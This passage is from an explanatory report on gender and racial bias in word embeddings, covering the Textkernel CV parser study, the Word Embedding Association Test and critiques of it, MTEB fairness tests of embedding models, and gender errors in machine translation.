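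Part of this was still a prototype. In one demonstration, Moody added the vector for "pregnant" to that of a striped top that a customer had liked, and the nearest garments included two striped tops suitable for pregnancy. Human stylists made the final decision about what to send, which Moody saw as a reason to move fast "without worrying too much about edge and corner cases". Stylists can catch an unsuitable blouse, but they are less likely to notice a small tendency spread over thousands of customers because they see one order at a time.

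Moody presented the gender information in the vectors as an attraction and called it astonishing that the computer had picked up gender without being taught it. The article ends with five shortcomings, none of them bias: the amount of text needed, the work of cleaning it, memory, databases and false positives. On false positives, Moody warns that a computer may treat something as relevant that a human expert would not.

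### The Textkernel study

The best-documented experiment was in CV parsing. A CV parser turns an applicant's document into database fields, such as name, job title and employer, so that recruiters can search them. *Word Embeddings vs Word Types for Sequence Labeling* (Tosik, Hansen and colleagues, 2015) tested whether word vectors would improve the extraction of these fields from German CVs. Tosik was at the University of Potsdam, and the other researchers worked for Textkernel, an Amsterdam company that sells a CV parser.

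They trained their own vectors with word2vec's skip-gram method. They tried texts including German Wikipedia and job advertisements, but the best vectors came from 200,000 CVs containing about 145.5 million words and symbols. Each vector had 150 numbers.

The parser itself was a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each word in a sequence, for example as the beginning of a job title or as part of a company name. For a sequence of words X, the probability of a sequence of labels Y is

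p(Y | X) = (1/Z) Πₜ exp( Σₖ λₖ fₖ(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, xₜ) )

Each f combines a feature of the word at position t, such as whether it has a capital letter, with the word's label and the label before it. Training sets the weights λ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tosik and colleagues added each of the 150 numbers in a word's vector as a separate feature.

The main alternative was to give the parser the identity of each word that occurred at least twice in the training documents. There were only 1,010 of these documents, and this method works badly for job titles that do not appear in them. Word vectors let the parser treat an unfamiliar title like familiar titles with similar vectors.

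Tosik and colleagues tested the parser on 214 more CVs from the same collection and 25 from a different field. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of extracted text that is right) with recall (the share of the right text that the parser finds).

| Features given to the parser | Personal details | Work experience | Work experience, unfamiliar CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
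| Hand-made features | 94.3 | 76.4 | not reported |
| Word vectors | 93.9 | 80.3 | not reported |
| Hand-made features and word identities | 95.1 | 80.6 | 65.6 |
| Hand-made features and word vectors | 96.0 | 84.0 | 73.8 |

Replacing word identities with word vectors raised the parser's F1 score on work experience from 80.6 to 84.0, and on the unfamiliar CVs from 65.6 to 73.8. Most of the gain came from finding text that the parser had missed. On the unfamiliar CVs, recall rose from 57.0 to 67.1, while precision rose by only one point. The figures for unfamiliar CVs are less certain because they come from only 25 documents.

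These are product tests, which measure the output of the working system, and they are much closer to real use than analogy questions. But Tosik and colleagues did not report results separately for men and women, and an average can hide differences between groups. For example, if the score were a simple average over CVs and men wrote 80% of them, a rise of 5 points for men and a fall of 3 for women would still raise the average by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4 points, which is the gain on work experience in the main test. A gain of 3.4 points for everyone would produce the same average. Translation quality scores can hide a wrong pronoun in a similar way.

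A difference between men and women is plausible in either direction. German job titles often have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "Ingenieur" and "Ingenieurin" for "engineer". If the labelled CVs contained few feminine forms, word vectors might have helped women more, by placing "Ingenieurin" near "Ingenieur". If feminine forms were also rare among the 200,000 CVs, their vectors would be less reliable and the benefit smaller. The researchers had labelled applicants' names in the main set, so they could have roughly compared men and women there, but the 25 unfamiliar CVs were too few for a comparison to mean much.

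The study's parser extracted information from CVs, marking where a job title began and ended. It did not rank applicants or judge whether they suited a job, so the study does not show that hiring software was biased. The parser also did not use the Google News vectors, so the stereotypes that Bolukbasi and colleagues measured in those vectors are not evidence about Textkernel's. For CV parsing, Bolukbasi and colleagues cite a different 2015 paper from the same company, by Hansen, Tosik and others, on how to get the best word vectors for the task.

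It is also unclear whether customers used any of this in 2015. Textkernel's *Sequence Labeling via Deep Learning*, an undated article on the company's website, describes the earlier combination of embeddings and conditional random fields as an experiment. The company dates the neural networks in its parser, which first look up each word's embedding, to late 2017. It reports relative improvements of 15 to 35% on work experience and 10 to 20% on education for English CVs, but no results by gender or ethnicity. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool dates from the same period, though news reports do not establish that it used word embeddings.

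Extraction can still affect who gets a job. Textkernel describes this kind of labelling as the foundation of all its products, including those that search for and match candidates. If a parser misses a job title, a recruiter who searches for that title may never see the applicant.

### The search for "John" and "Mary"

The best-known example of harm from an embedding in a product is a thought experiment. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory had 127 student pages that differed only in the names. An embedding could improve the search by linking "PhD student" with "graduate research assistant", the directory's term. But the vectors also place computer science terms closer to male names than to female ones, so the search engine would rank John's page above Mary's even if the two were otherwise identical.

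Bolukbasi and colleagues call the example hypothetical and did not test it on a search engine. It would happen only if the engine compared the query with the names on the page and no later step cancelled the effect.

Even a small effect can decide the order, because the pages are otherwise tied. Suppose a search engine takes 90% of a page's score from its existing methods and 10% from an embedding. Both pages score 0.80 on the existing methods, and the embedding gives John's page 0.52 and Mary's 0.50. John's page then ranks first, with a total of 0.772 to Mary's 0.770. If Mary's page had scored 0.81 on the existing methods, its total would have been 0.779 and it would have ranked first. In this invented case, the bias changes the order only when the pages' other scores are nearly equal, which is also when the bias is hardest to justify.

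A company that monitored its search quality would probably not have noticed the bias. A common measure, discounted cumulative gain, scores each result by its relevance and gives less weight to results further down the page. A result with relevance grade g at position r adds (2ᵍ − 1) / log₂(r + 1) to the total. If both students' pages have grade 3, the first result adds 7 and the second 4.42, for a total of 11.42 whichever student is listed first. Putting all the men ahead of equally relevant women would therefore not lower the engine's score.

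### What adopters could not look up

On its project page, Google described the source of the Google News vectors only as "part of" a news dataset. It did not list the years or publications, or explain how it had selected the articles. It reported a best accuracy of over 70% on the makers' test sets, but did not mention uses to avoid or differences between groups of people. At the end of the page, it asked users to report back when they obtained "some amazing results".

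Without documentation, an adopter could still find a stereotype by comparing the vector for "nurse" with those for "she" and "he", but the published scores gave no reason to try. No one outside Google had the training articles, so even a suspicious adopter could not trace an association to its sources or check whether a rare word's vector depended on a handful of sentences.

Two later proposals set out what makers of datasets and models should disclose. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets. A datasheet records why and how the makers collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned it, and which uses are unsuitable. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a trained model's intended uses, training data and limitations, and report test results broken down by group, such as gender or age.

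For the Google News vectors, a datasheet would have described the news articles they were trained on, and a model card could have warned against using the vectors to rank people. Results by group, such as separate error rates for women and men, are harder to supply for word vectors than for a CV parser, because the vectors make no decisions about anyone until an adopter builds something with them. The maker can test the vectors for stereotypes and publish the results, and the adopter can test the product, but neither test fully replaces the other. A model card also reports only the tests that someone chose to run.

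Stanford's 2025 GloVe release came with better documentation but no bias test. Carlson and colleagues give the exact Wikipedia file, the version of the program that split the text into words, and most of the random seeds. For Dolma, the large public text collection behind one of the two new embeddings, they state how much came from each source, including 68.9 billion words and symbols from Reddit. These details answer many of the questions in a datasheet. Their quality tests include the 2013 analogy set, on which the old and new 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire score 0.717 and 0.718.

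Carlson and colleagues also list new words to show that the vocabulary is up to date, including "nonbinary", "latinx", "transwoman" and "bipoc". The list shows that these words now have vectors, but not which words lie close to them. The researchers recommend the new vectors for chatbots, among other uses.

One of their tests, which they ran to check how current the vectors were, did pick up a difference between groups of people. They trained a system to recognise names and tested it on 2023 news articles from 47 countries, leaving out American outlets. The system labelled the surname of Brazil's former president Bolsonaro as a place when it used the 2014 vectors, and correctly as a person when it used the new ones. Unlike the analogy set, this test includes items where mishandling an unfamiliar name counts as an error.

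### Current models and the MTEB benchmark

Developers usually compare newer text embedding models on MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. When it appeared in 2022, it had eight kinds of task, including classification, clustering and retrieval, but none measured social bias. A developer who chooses a model by its overall MTEB score can miss its biases, much as one who chose word vectors by analogy accuracy could in 2013.

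Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) at Malt, a French marketplace for freelancers, tested what such a score does not measure. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* compares eleven openly available models, from the older E5 family to newer ones such as Qwen3 Embedding. The researchers used a language model to write 4,019 freelancer profiles and 200 project descriptions in five languages. For 669 of the profiles, they also made a second version that differed only in signs of gender, such as pronouns, word endings and the form of a job title.

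They ranked each twin against the same competitors and compared the two positions. This avoids the weakness of ordinary relevance scores, because the twins are equally qualified by design and any gap between their positions counts as an error.

The table gives results for project descriptions in French. "Both in top ten" is the share of cases where both twins made the top ten, out of all cases where at least one did. "Direction" runs from −1 (every difference favours the masculine twin) to 1 (every difference favours the feminine twin).

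| Model | MTEB score | Both in top ten | Direction | Average shift in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (large) | 38.50 | 0.14 | −0.96 | 431 |
| Arctic Embed (l) | 39.66 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 109 |
| BGE (m3) | 54.59 | 0.59 | −0.36 | 152 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, l) | 58.36 | 0.74 | −0.04 | 114 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 64.65 | 0.83 | −0.22 | 106 |
| PPLX Embed (0.6B) | 65.41 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 122 |

E5 (large) and the first Arctic Embed (l) have almost the same MTEB score, but E5 ranked the masculine profile higher nearly every time the twins' positions differed, while Arctic Embed ranked neither version consistently higher. Arctic Embed's rankings may be more stable partly because it was trained mainly for English, so French word endings would have little effect on them. Most of the movement behind the large average shifts happened far below the positions a recruiter would look at, so the share of twins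 that stay in the top ten together is more relevant to hiring.

Arctic Embed (v2, l) was the best of the eleven models at finding suitable freelancers for project descriptions, and it also showed little consistent preference for either gender in French, Spanish or German, so fairness did not require lower quality. Even so, when at least one twin made the top ten in Spanish, both did in only 53% of cases.

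Malt, a company that works with such models, ran this test after their makers had released them. Jouanneau and colleagues built it as an extra task in MTEB's format, so a maker could run it before release. They write that the methods used to check hiring tools for bias are rarely fully transparent. They also warn that a good result doesn't prove a model is fair, since the test measures only how rankings change with masculine and feminine wording.

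In English, no model changed the twins' ranking by as much as half a place on average. But the English twins differed by only a few pronouns, and the test did not vary applicants' names, so it does not show how names such as John and Mary would affect these models' rankings.

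## How the bias was found between 2015 and 2017

Google announced word2vec in August 2013. The earliest account of gender stereotypes in its vectors that later researchers credit appeared more than two years after that, on 29 October 2015, and two research groups followed in July and August 2016. All three used the subtractions and cosine similarities that developers had already been using on analogy questions, but applied them to words for which no benchmark had a right answer. The calculations required no new data or faster computers.

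### Hints before 2015

Psychologists had been measuring stereotypes with word lists since 1998, when Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published the Implicit Association Test. Participants sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys as quickly as they can. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and researchers treat the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly people associate the ideas. Other versions use names typical of white and Black Americans, or men's and women's names.

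In 2012 the psychologist Dermot Lynott and colleagues tried to explain the results of this test by how often words occur together in text. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, had been giving talks since 2001 on the idea that people learn what words mean from how others use them. She first tried to apply the idea to human bias in 2008, an attempt she described as "only semi-successful" in a July 2016 blog post. A second attempt in 2013 went better, but the undergraduate who worked on it had no time to publish. These early studies were about people, so a firm choosing word vectors in 2014 had little reason to come across them.

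### Professor reviews

In *Rejecting the gender binary*, the historian Schmidt (2015) described a word2vec model trained on about 14 million student reviews from Rate My Professors. Schmidt wanted to know how gender shapes the language of the reviews. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gave a gender direction, and the most strongly gendered words along it included "jerk" for men and "ditzy" for women.

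Schmidt then removed the gender component from every vector. "Guy" moved from the 1,826th closest word to "she" to about the sixth. "Professor" replaced "teacher" among the nearest neighbours of "she", perhaps because students use the grander title more often for men.

The same operation produced a list of what Schmidt called gendered synonyms. A program removed gender from the words that leaned male and the words that leaned female, then kept the 377 pairs in which each word was the other's closest partner. The list begins with pairs such as "he" and "she", and further down "genius" is paired with "goddess", "surgeon" with "nurse" and "philosopher" with "sociologist". Some pairs, such as "willy" and "np", are noise. Schmidt was also unsure whether the formula for ordering the list was right.

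Schmidt had trained this model on the reviews, so the pairs are evidence about how students write. They don't show that anything was wrong with the vectors other people were downloading. The post mentions a "bias detector" as a possible application, but its main purpose was to help scholars notice things in texts they would otherwise miss.

### 150 analogies and ten raters

In July 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues, at Boston University and Microsoft Research, published a study of the Google News vectors, the file that adopters could download. They started with the 50,000 most frequent entries and kept lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 characters, which left 26,377. They wrote that one might have hoped for little sexism in these vectors, since professional journalists had written much of the training text.

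"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" begins by ranking occupations along the line from "she" to "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. Ten crowd workers in the United States judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their ratings agreed only partly with the occupations' positions on the line (a correlation of 0.51). Stanford's GloVe vectors, trained on different text by a different method, ranked the occupations in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81).

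The better-known part of the study concerns analogies. An ordinary analogy question supplies three words, and whoever writes "man is to doctor as woman is to x" has already chosen to ask about doctors. Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied only "she" and "he" and had a program score every pair of words x and y:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

A pair gets a high score if the step from y to x runs in nearly the same direction as the step from "he" to "she". The limit on distance keeps out unrelated words. The vectors all have length 1, so two words can form a pair only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.5. Without the limit, the best female partner for the vast majority of words would be "her".

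Ten workers then judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. They rated 72 pairs, such as "queen" and "king", as appropriate analogies and 29 as stereotypes. All ten called "midwife" and "doctor" a stereotype, and nine said the same of "sewing" and "carpentry". The paper says a pair counted as a stereotype if at least five workers called it one, but the ratings in its appendix give 29 only if the threshold is six. Exactly five workers rated each of nine more pairs, including "hairdresser" and "barber", as a stereotype.

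The 29 pairs show that many of the strongest gender contrasts in the file were ones that Americans recognise as stereotypes. They don't measure how common stereotypes are among all 26,377 words, because the formula looks for pairs that differ by gender. The paper discusses race in only one paragraph, near the end. Along a line from "minorities" to "whites", the occupations closest to "whites" included "parliamentarian" and "lawyer", and those closest to "minorities" included "butler" and "footballer".

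### The Word Embedding Association Test

Bryson was by then working with Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton, and wrote that they had been "somewhat scooped". They had heard about the other project a couple of months earlier and understood that it had been going on for years. So some researchers knew about the bias well before July 2016, but adopters had no way to learn of it until someone published. The Princeton and Bath group released a draft in August 2016, and *Science* published the final version on 14 April 2017, three years and eight months after Google's announcement.

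In that version, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the psychologists' test to vectors, with cosine similarity in place of reaction time. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as science words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male words and female words. Each target word w gets a score:

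s(w) = mean cosine similarity of w to the words in A − mean cosine similarity of w to the words in B

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

Take an invented case with two science words and two arts words.

| Target word | Mean similarity to male words | Mean similarity to female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
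| physics | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| chemistry | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| poetry | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| dance | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.12 |

The mean is 0.08 for science and −0.08 for arts, a difference of 0.16. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.086, so d is 0.16 / 0.086, or 1.86, out of a maximum of 2. If all four scores were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.86, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so it can be high even when the differences in similarity are tiny.

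To check whether chance could explain a result, the test divides the same target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the one observed. Two sets of two words allow only six divisions, too few to rule out chance. Two sets of eight, a common size in the study, allow 12,870.

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests on GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl, and repeated them on the Google News vectors. The table gives nine of the results. A positive number means the first group is more strongly associated with the first attribute than the second group is.

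| Groups compared | Attributes | GloVe | Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| White, Black Americans' names (psychology list) | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| White, Black Americans' names (résumé study) | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The résumé names again | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 1.28 | 0.72 |
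| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female words | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The gender results are almost the same in both embeddings. The race results are weaker in the Google News vectors, and two of the three fall below 0.8, the threshold psychologists conventionally use for a large effect. The researchers attributed the difference to the smaller body of text, in which many of the names are rare. Even for GloVe, they dropped 18 of the 50 African American names on the psychologists' list because they appeared too infrequently, so the result doesn't cover the rarest names.

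The résumé names come from an experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered about 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and applicants with typically white names got 50% more invitations to interview. The vectors also place the typically white names closer to pleasant words. This is consistent with the idea that associations in language contribute to discrimination, but the test of the vectors involved no employers or hiring software.

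Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words by how much closer each lay to female words than to male ones, and compared the scores with labour statistics on the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. Many official job titles have several words, but GloVe has vectors only for single words, so the researchers shortened titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out occupations that they could not shorten. A similar comparison for names that both men and women use gave a correlation of 0.84 with census figures from 1990.

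### Tests without an answer key

Earlier benchmarks tested gender only in words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" and "sister". The researchers who found the bias tested occupations such as nurse and surgeon, as well as first names, so they needed another standard for judging the results. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers, while Caliskan and colleagues used published psychology experiments and government statistics. Caliskan and colleagues also took all their WEAT word lists from earlier studies, so they couldn't have picked the words to suit the result.

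Noticing that word embeddings contained gender information was not enough to recognize it as a bias. Moody, at Stitch Fix, noticed it in March 2015 and welcomed it. Seven months later, Schmidt examined the same property as someone who studies gendered language, and found that it extended to the words "surgeon" and "nurse".

Caliskan and colleagues tested a published file of word vectors instead of training their own, so that their results would reflect what real applications might contain. This made the finding relevant to anyone who had already built that file into a product.

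### Accurate associations and the word "bias"

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a definition of bias under which a gender-neutral word should be equally close to "he" and "she". "Nurse" is gender-neutral because nursing is open to both sexes, so its vector is biased under the definition because it lies near the female words. This is so even though most nurses are women, and the result for occupations could therefore be read as a defence of the vectors.

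In the August draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) instead used "bias" for any prior information that a learner brings to a task and reserved "prejudice" for the harmful kind. (Caliskan-Islam is the Caliskan of the *Science* paper.) In their sense of the word, the pleasantness of flowers and the share of women among nurses are both biases. The three researchers argued that no algorithm can tell prejudice from other bias, because the difference lies in the consequences. A user would want the stereotyped associations when studying old job advertisements to learn which jobs men and women did, but not when assessing applicants.

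The draft also included the claim that "bias is meaning", and that removing bias from vectors therefore removes meaning. The language researcher Hal Daumé III objected in the comments on Princeton CITP's announcement, *Language necessarily contains human biases*. Daumé wrote that being male is correlated with being a doctor but is not part of what "doctor" means, and that the slogan seemed either unclear or true by definition. Bryson conceded that saying all bias is meaning might go too far, but defended the underlying view that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use. The version in *Science* omits the slogan, and its title does not include the word "necessarily".

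The argument about words reflected a practical disagreement over how to deal with the bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended correcting the vectors and erring on the side of neutrality. The August draft described that as "fairness through blindness" and proposed instead controlling how a system uses its associations. Bryson also asked who should decide what corrected language looks like, and whether technology companies would end up setting the norms.

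Accuracy is a weak defence when a product deals with individuals. Labour statistics can be right about programmers in general and still add nothing about an applicant whose résumé already shows that she is a programmer. The defence doesn't apply to the names at all, since no statistic makes "Emily" more pleasant than "Lakisha".

### Analogies that could not return "doctor"

The analogies that made the finding famous are the weakest evidence for it. Nissim and colleagues reran the best-known analogies on the Google News vectors without the rule that excludes input words as answers.

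| Question | Standard code | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to x | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to x | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to x | homemaker | computer programmer |

The answers in the right-hand column don't show that the vectors are unbiased, however. When input words are allowed as answers, the arithmetic often returns one of them even where the right answer is a different word. For example, it returns "king" for "man is to king as woman is to x", so it could return "doctor" even if the vectors were biased.

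The program that generated analogies from "she" and "he" avoids the problem of leading questions, but it can't pair "doctor" with "doctor" either, because the difference between a vector and itself is zero and the formula gives the pair a score of 0. Its results also depend on the vocabulary size and the distance limit. When Nissim and colleagues used the formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to x" with the original settings, it returned "midwife". With a vocabulary of 100,000 words instead of 50,000, it returned "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th by frequency and so was just outside the original vocabulary. A smaller vocabulary and a stricter distance limit gave "doctors".

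The analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 paper, "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?", couldn't have come from their own analogy generator. The generator used only the more frequent words in the embedding, and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th by frequency, too low to be included. The analogy came from the standard method, which doesn't allow any of the input terms, here including "computer programmer", as the answer.

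The meaning of some of these answers is also unclear. A gynecologist is a doctor whose patients are women, so "gynecologist" fits a sensible reading of the question and is not obviously a stereotype. If the question ends with "dog" instead of "woman", the answer is "veterinarian".

People who expect a biased answer can usually find one. Nissim and colleagues examined three versions of a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias. In the first version, Manzini's group had accidentally entered its questions the wrong way round and still reported stereotypes. That version printed "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" when the vectors had produced the reverse. In the third version, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues repeated the search.

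None of this affects WEAT or the ranking of occupations along the gender direction, because neither relies on completing analogies. Nissim and colleagues themselves accept that embeddings contain human biases and cite Caliskan and colleagues as evidence.

### How far to trust a WEAT score

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT can report a bias where the text has none. They call a word neutral if its vector has the same dot product with the vectors of both attribute words. WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, and a vector's length depends on how frequent its word is. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 2 and a dot product of 2 with each of two attribute vectors, whose lengths are 4 and 5. Its cosine similarities are then 0.25 and 0.20, so the word seems more strongly associated with the first attribute only because the two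 attribute words differ in frequency.

Comparing two target sets cancels this error only if both sets are equally close to the attribute words overall. The problem is usually small for gender, since "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common. Pleasant and unpleasant words are not balanced in this way, so the objection is stronger against the results on race and age. Ethayarajh and colleagues' conclusion that WEAT systematically overestimates bias seems too strong, because the same error could also lower the score of words that do have an association. Their proof also assumes that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics perfectly, which real vectors don't.

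Their second objection is that the choice of words can decide the result. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results have an effect size of 2, the maximum, and a p-value of 0. But with only one word per set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, whatever the vectors are. The p-value is also meaningless, because two target words can be arranged in only two ways. Caliskan and colleagues never used fewer than six words per set, so the example casts less doubt on their lists than on very short ones.

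A WEAT score is also purely relative. GloVe scored 1.21 on the test of young and old people's names, but *ML-EAT* (2024) broke the score into its parts and found that both sets of names were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, the young names more so. The high score therefore doesn't mean that the vectors placed old people's names near unpleasant words. The difference between the two sets of names disappeared in the Google News vectors.

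The results on race depend heavily on how the vectors were made. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) ran the same tests on embeddings that different programs produced from English Wikipedia. CBOW and skip-gram are word2vec's two training methods, and fastText is a later program that also uses fragments of words. An asterisk marks results that chance could explain.

| Groups compared | CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
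|---|---|---|---|
| White, Black Americans' names (psychology list) | −0.28* | 1.16 | −0.09* |
| White, Black Americans' names (résumé study) | −0.35* | 1.36 | −0.17* |
| Male, female names with career, family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| Mathematics, arts with male, female words | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 |

The link between women's names and family appears in all three, and it was also strong in the fastText vectors for all six other languages Lauscher and Glavaš tested. The association between race and pleasantness appears only with GloVe. The results also depend on the training text. GloVe vectors trained on tweets showed no significant link between mathematics and male words, which surprised Lauscher and Glavaš because they had expected social media to be more biased than an encyclopedia. In Turkish, the association between mathematics and male words was reversed.

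An adopter in 2017 could therefore be fairly confident that any general English embedding associated careers with men. But the adopter had to test the file itself to learn whether it also associated Black Americans' names less strongly with pleasant words.

### Groups that no list names

WEAT measures only the associations that someone chooses to test. Its first word lists came from American psychology, so they covered the groups that American psychologists study. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, give the example of caste. An expert in the United States may never think to test for it, and would then miss an embedding's associations with certain Indian surnames.

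They wrote a program that looks for biases without being told which groups to compare. It starts with an embedding and a list of first names from US birth records, and removes names such as "May" and "Virginia" that have other common uses. It then clusters the remaining names into 12 groups by their vectors. Nobody labels the groups, but they turned out to reflect race, age and gender. One consisted of evidently Israeli names, a group that few testers would have thought to define.

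The program also sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food or occupations. Within each category, it picks the three words most strongly associated with each cluster of names. With hundreds of combinations, some strong associations will arise by chance. To estimate how many, the program randomly rotates all the word vectors while leaving the names where they are, which destroys any real relationship between the two, and repeats the search 10,000 times. It reports only associations stronger than the random ones and limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

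In the Google News vectors, the program found one cluster of names associated with "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported", and another with "aggravated robbery". The researchers asked American crowd workers about society's stereotypes, not their own opinions, and the workers largely agreed that these associations matched existing prejudices. The program also found offensive associations in the version of the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had corrected for gender, although it found far fewer for the most strongly male and female clusters.

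Swinger and colleagues suggest that an embedding could get a "green light" if their program finds few or no biases in it, but that result would cover only the names the program was given. Their list contained first names from the United States, so the program would have missed caste bias, their own example, unless someone had added Indian surnames. It also can't examine groups that have no typical names, such as people with a disability.

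David Rozado's wide screening of popular embeddings, published in 2020, covered some of those groups, though he still had to choose which groups to include. He compared names and descriptive terms with long lists of positive and negative words. He confirmed the negative associations with African American names in most of the embeddings. He also found negative associations with working-class people, the elderly and political conservatives, groups that earlier studies had rarely tested, and some gender associations that ran opposite to those usually reported.

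## Gender errors in machine translation, from first reports to today

Machine translation is the best-documented case of gender stereotypes in the output of a finished language product. Anyone who reads both languages can see the errors without examining word embeddings, and researchers described them about a decade before anyone tested embeddings for bias. The errors persisted despite this, and embeddings can only partly explain them.

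### How a translator picks a pronoun

Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". English distinguishes the two but leaves most nouns neutral, while Spanish marks gender on nouns and the words that agree with them. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a survey by Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021), gives the example "He is a good friend". The Turkish version, "O iyi bir arkadaş", can refer to a man or a woman, but Spanish marks the friend's gender on the pronoun, article, adjective and noun. A system that translates from Turkish to English, or from English to Spanish, often has to supply a gender that the source doesn't contain.

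"O bir doktor" means "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". In a transformer, the usual design for neural translators, an embedding layer first turns each of the three Turkish words into a vector. The encoder, the half of the network that reads the source, then repeatedly mixes these vectors, so the numbers for "o" come to depend on "doktor" as well. The other half, the decoder, writes the English one word at a time. It calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks one, passes it through an embedding layer of its own and calculates the probabilities for the next word. The probability of a whole translation y of a sentence x is the product of these steps:

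p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The pronoun comes first here, so the system determines the doctor's gender before it writes "doctor". A link between doctors and men could be in the vector for "doktor", in the layers that mix the vectors, or in the decoder. Training adjusts all three parts together to make the human translations in the training data more probable.

The way a system chooses its output can then exaggerate what the network has learned. Suppose 70% of comparable training sentences have "he" and 30% have "she", and the network reproduces those odds exactly. A system that always takes the likelier word will write "he" every time, even if its vectors exaggerate nothing. Real systems often use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Savoldi and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Roberts and others that beam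 search favours the more frequent pronoun, whereas drawing words at random according to their probabilities does not.

Sometimes the text does specify a person's gender, but in another sentence. Machine Translation Weekly's *Gender and Machine Translation* (2019) explains that most systems then translated one sentence at a time. When translating "My doctor told me to stay at home", they could not use an earlier sentence that identified the doctor as a woman, so the safest guess was the most frequent form.

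### Reports from before neural translation

Savoldi and colleagues trace the first account of the problem to a 2004 study by Frank and others, who found that English–German systems had severe difficulty with gender agreement. The best-known early reports came from Gendered Innovations, a project led by the Stanford historian of science Londa Schiebinger. The project's *Machine Translation* describes a "masculine default" in Google Translate and its competitor Systran, which overused "he" and "him" even where the text clearly referred to a woman. In July 2012 the project held a workshop on solutions, to which Schiebinger had invited Google. Two years later Schiebinger reported that when she put a newspaper interview with herself through a commercial translator, it repeatedly called her "he".

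Google didn't move to neural translation until 2016. The systems that Schiebinger's group described looked up possible matches for a phrase in large collections of translated text, then chose among them partly by frequency. Masculine pronouns were more common in those collections, so they were more common in the output. These systems made gender errors without word embeddings, so embeddings can't be the whole cause, although *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020) attributes Google Translate's gender bias to the embeddings it has used since 2016. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that gender problems occur in all three generations of the technology: systems built on hand-written rules, statistical systems and neural ones.

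Gender errors in machine translation combine a general preference for masculine forms with stereotypes about particular occupations. A later case study, Gendered Innovations' *Machine Learning*, attributes the masculine default to "he" being twice as common as "she" on the web. But frequency alone doesn't explain why Google Translate used to call nurses "she", since a system based only on frequency would call them "he". Fixing one of these problems therefore may not fix the other.

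The project's researchers also recognized that balancing the pronouns in the training text would not be enough, because a system that ignored context would then assign the wrong gender to men and women at random. They warned of a feedback loop in which translated pages with too many masculine pronouns go back onto the web and can become training data.

### Twelve languages and 1,019 occupations

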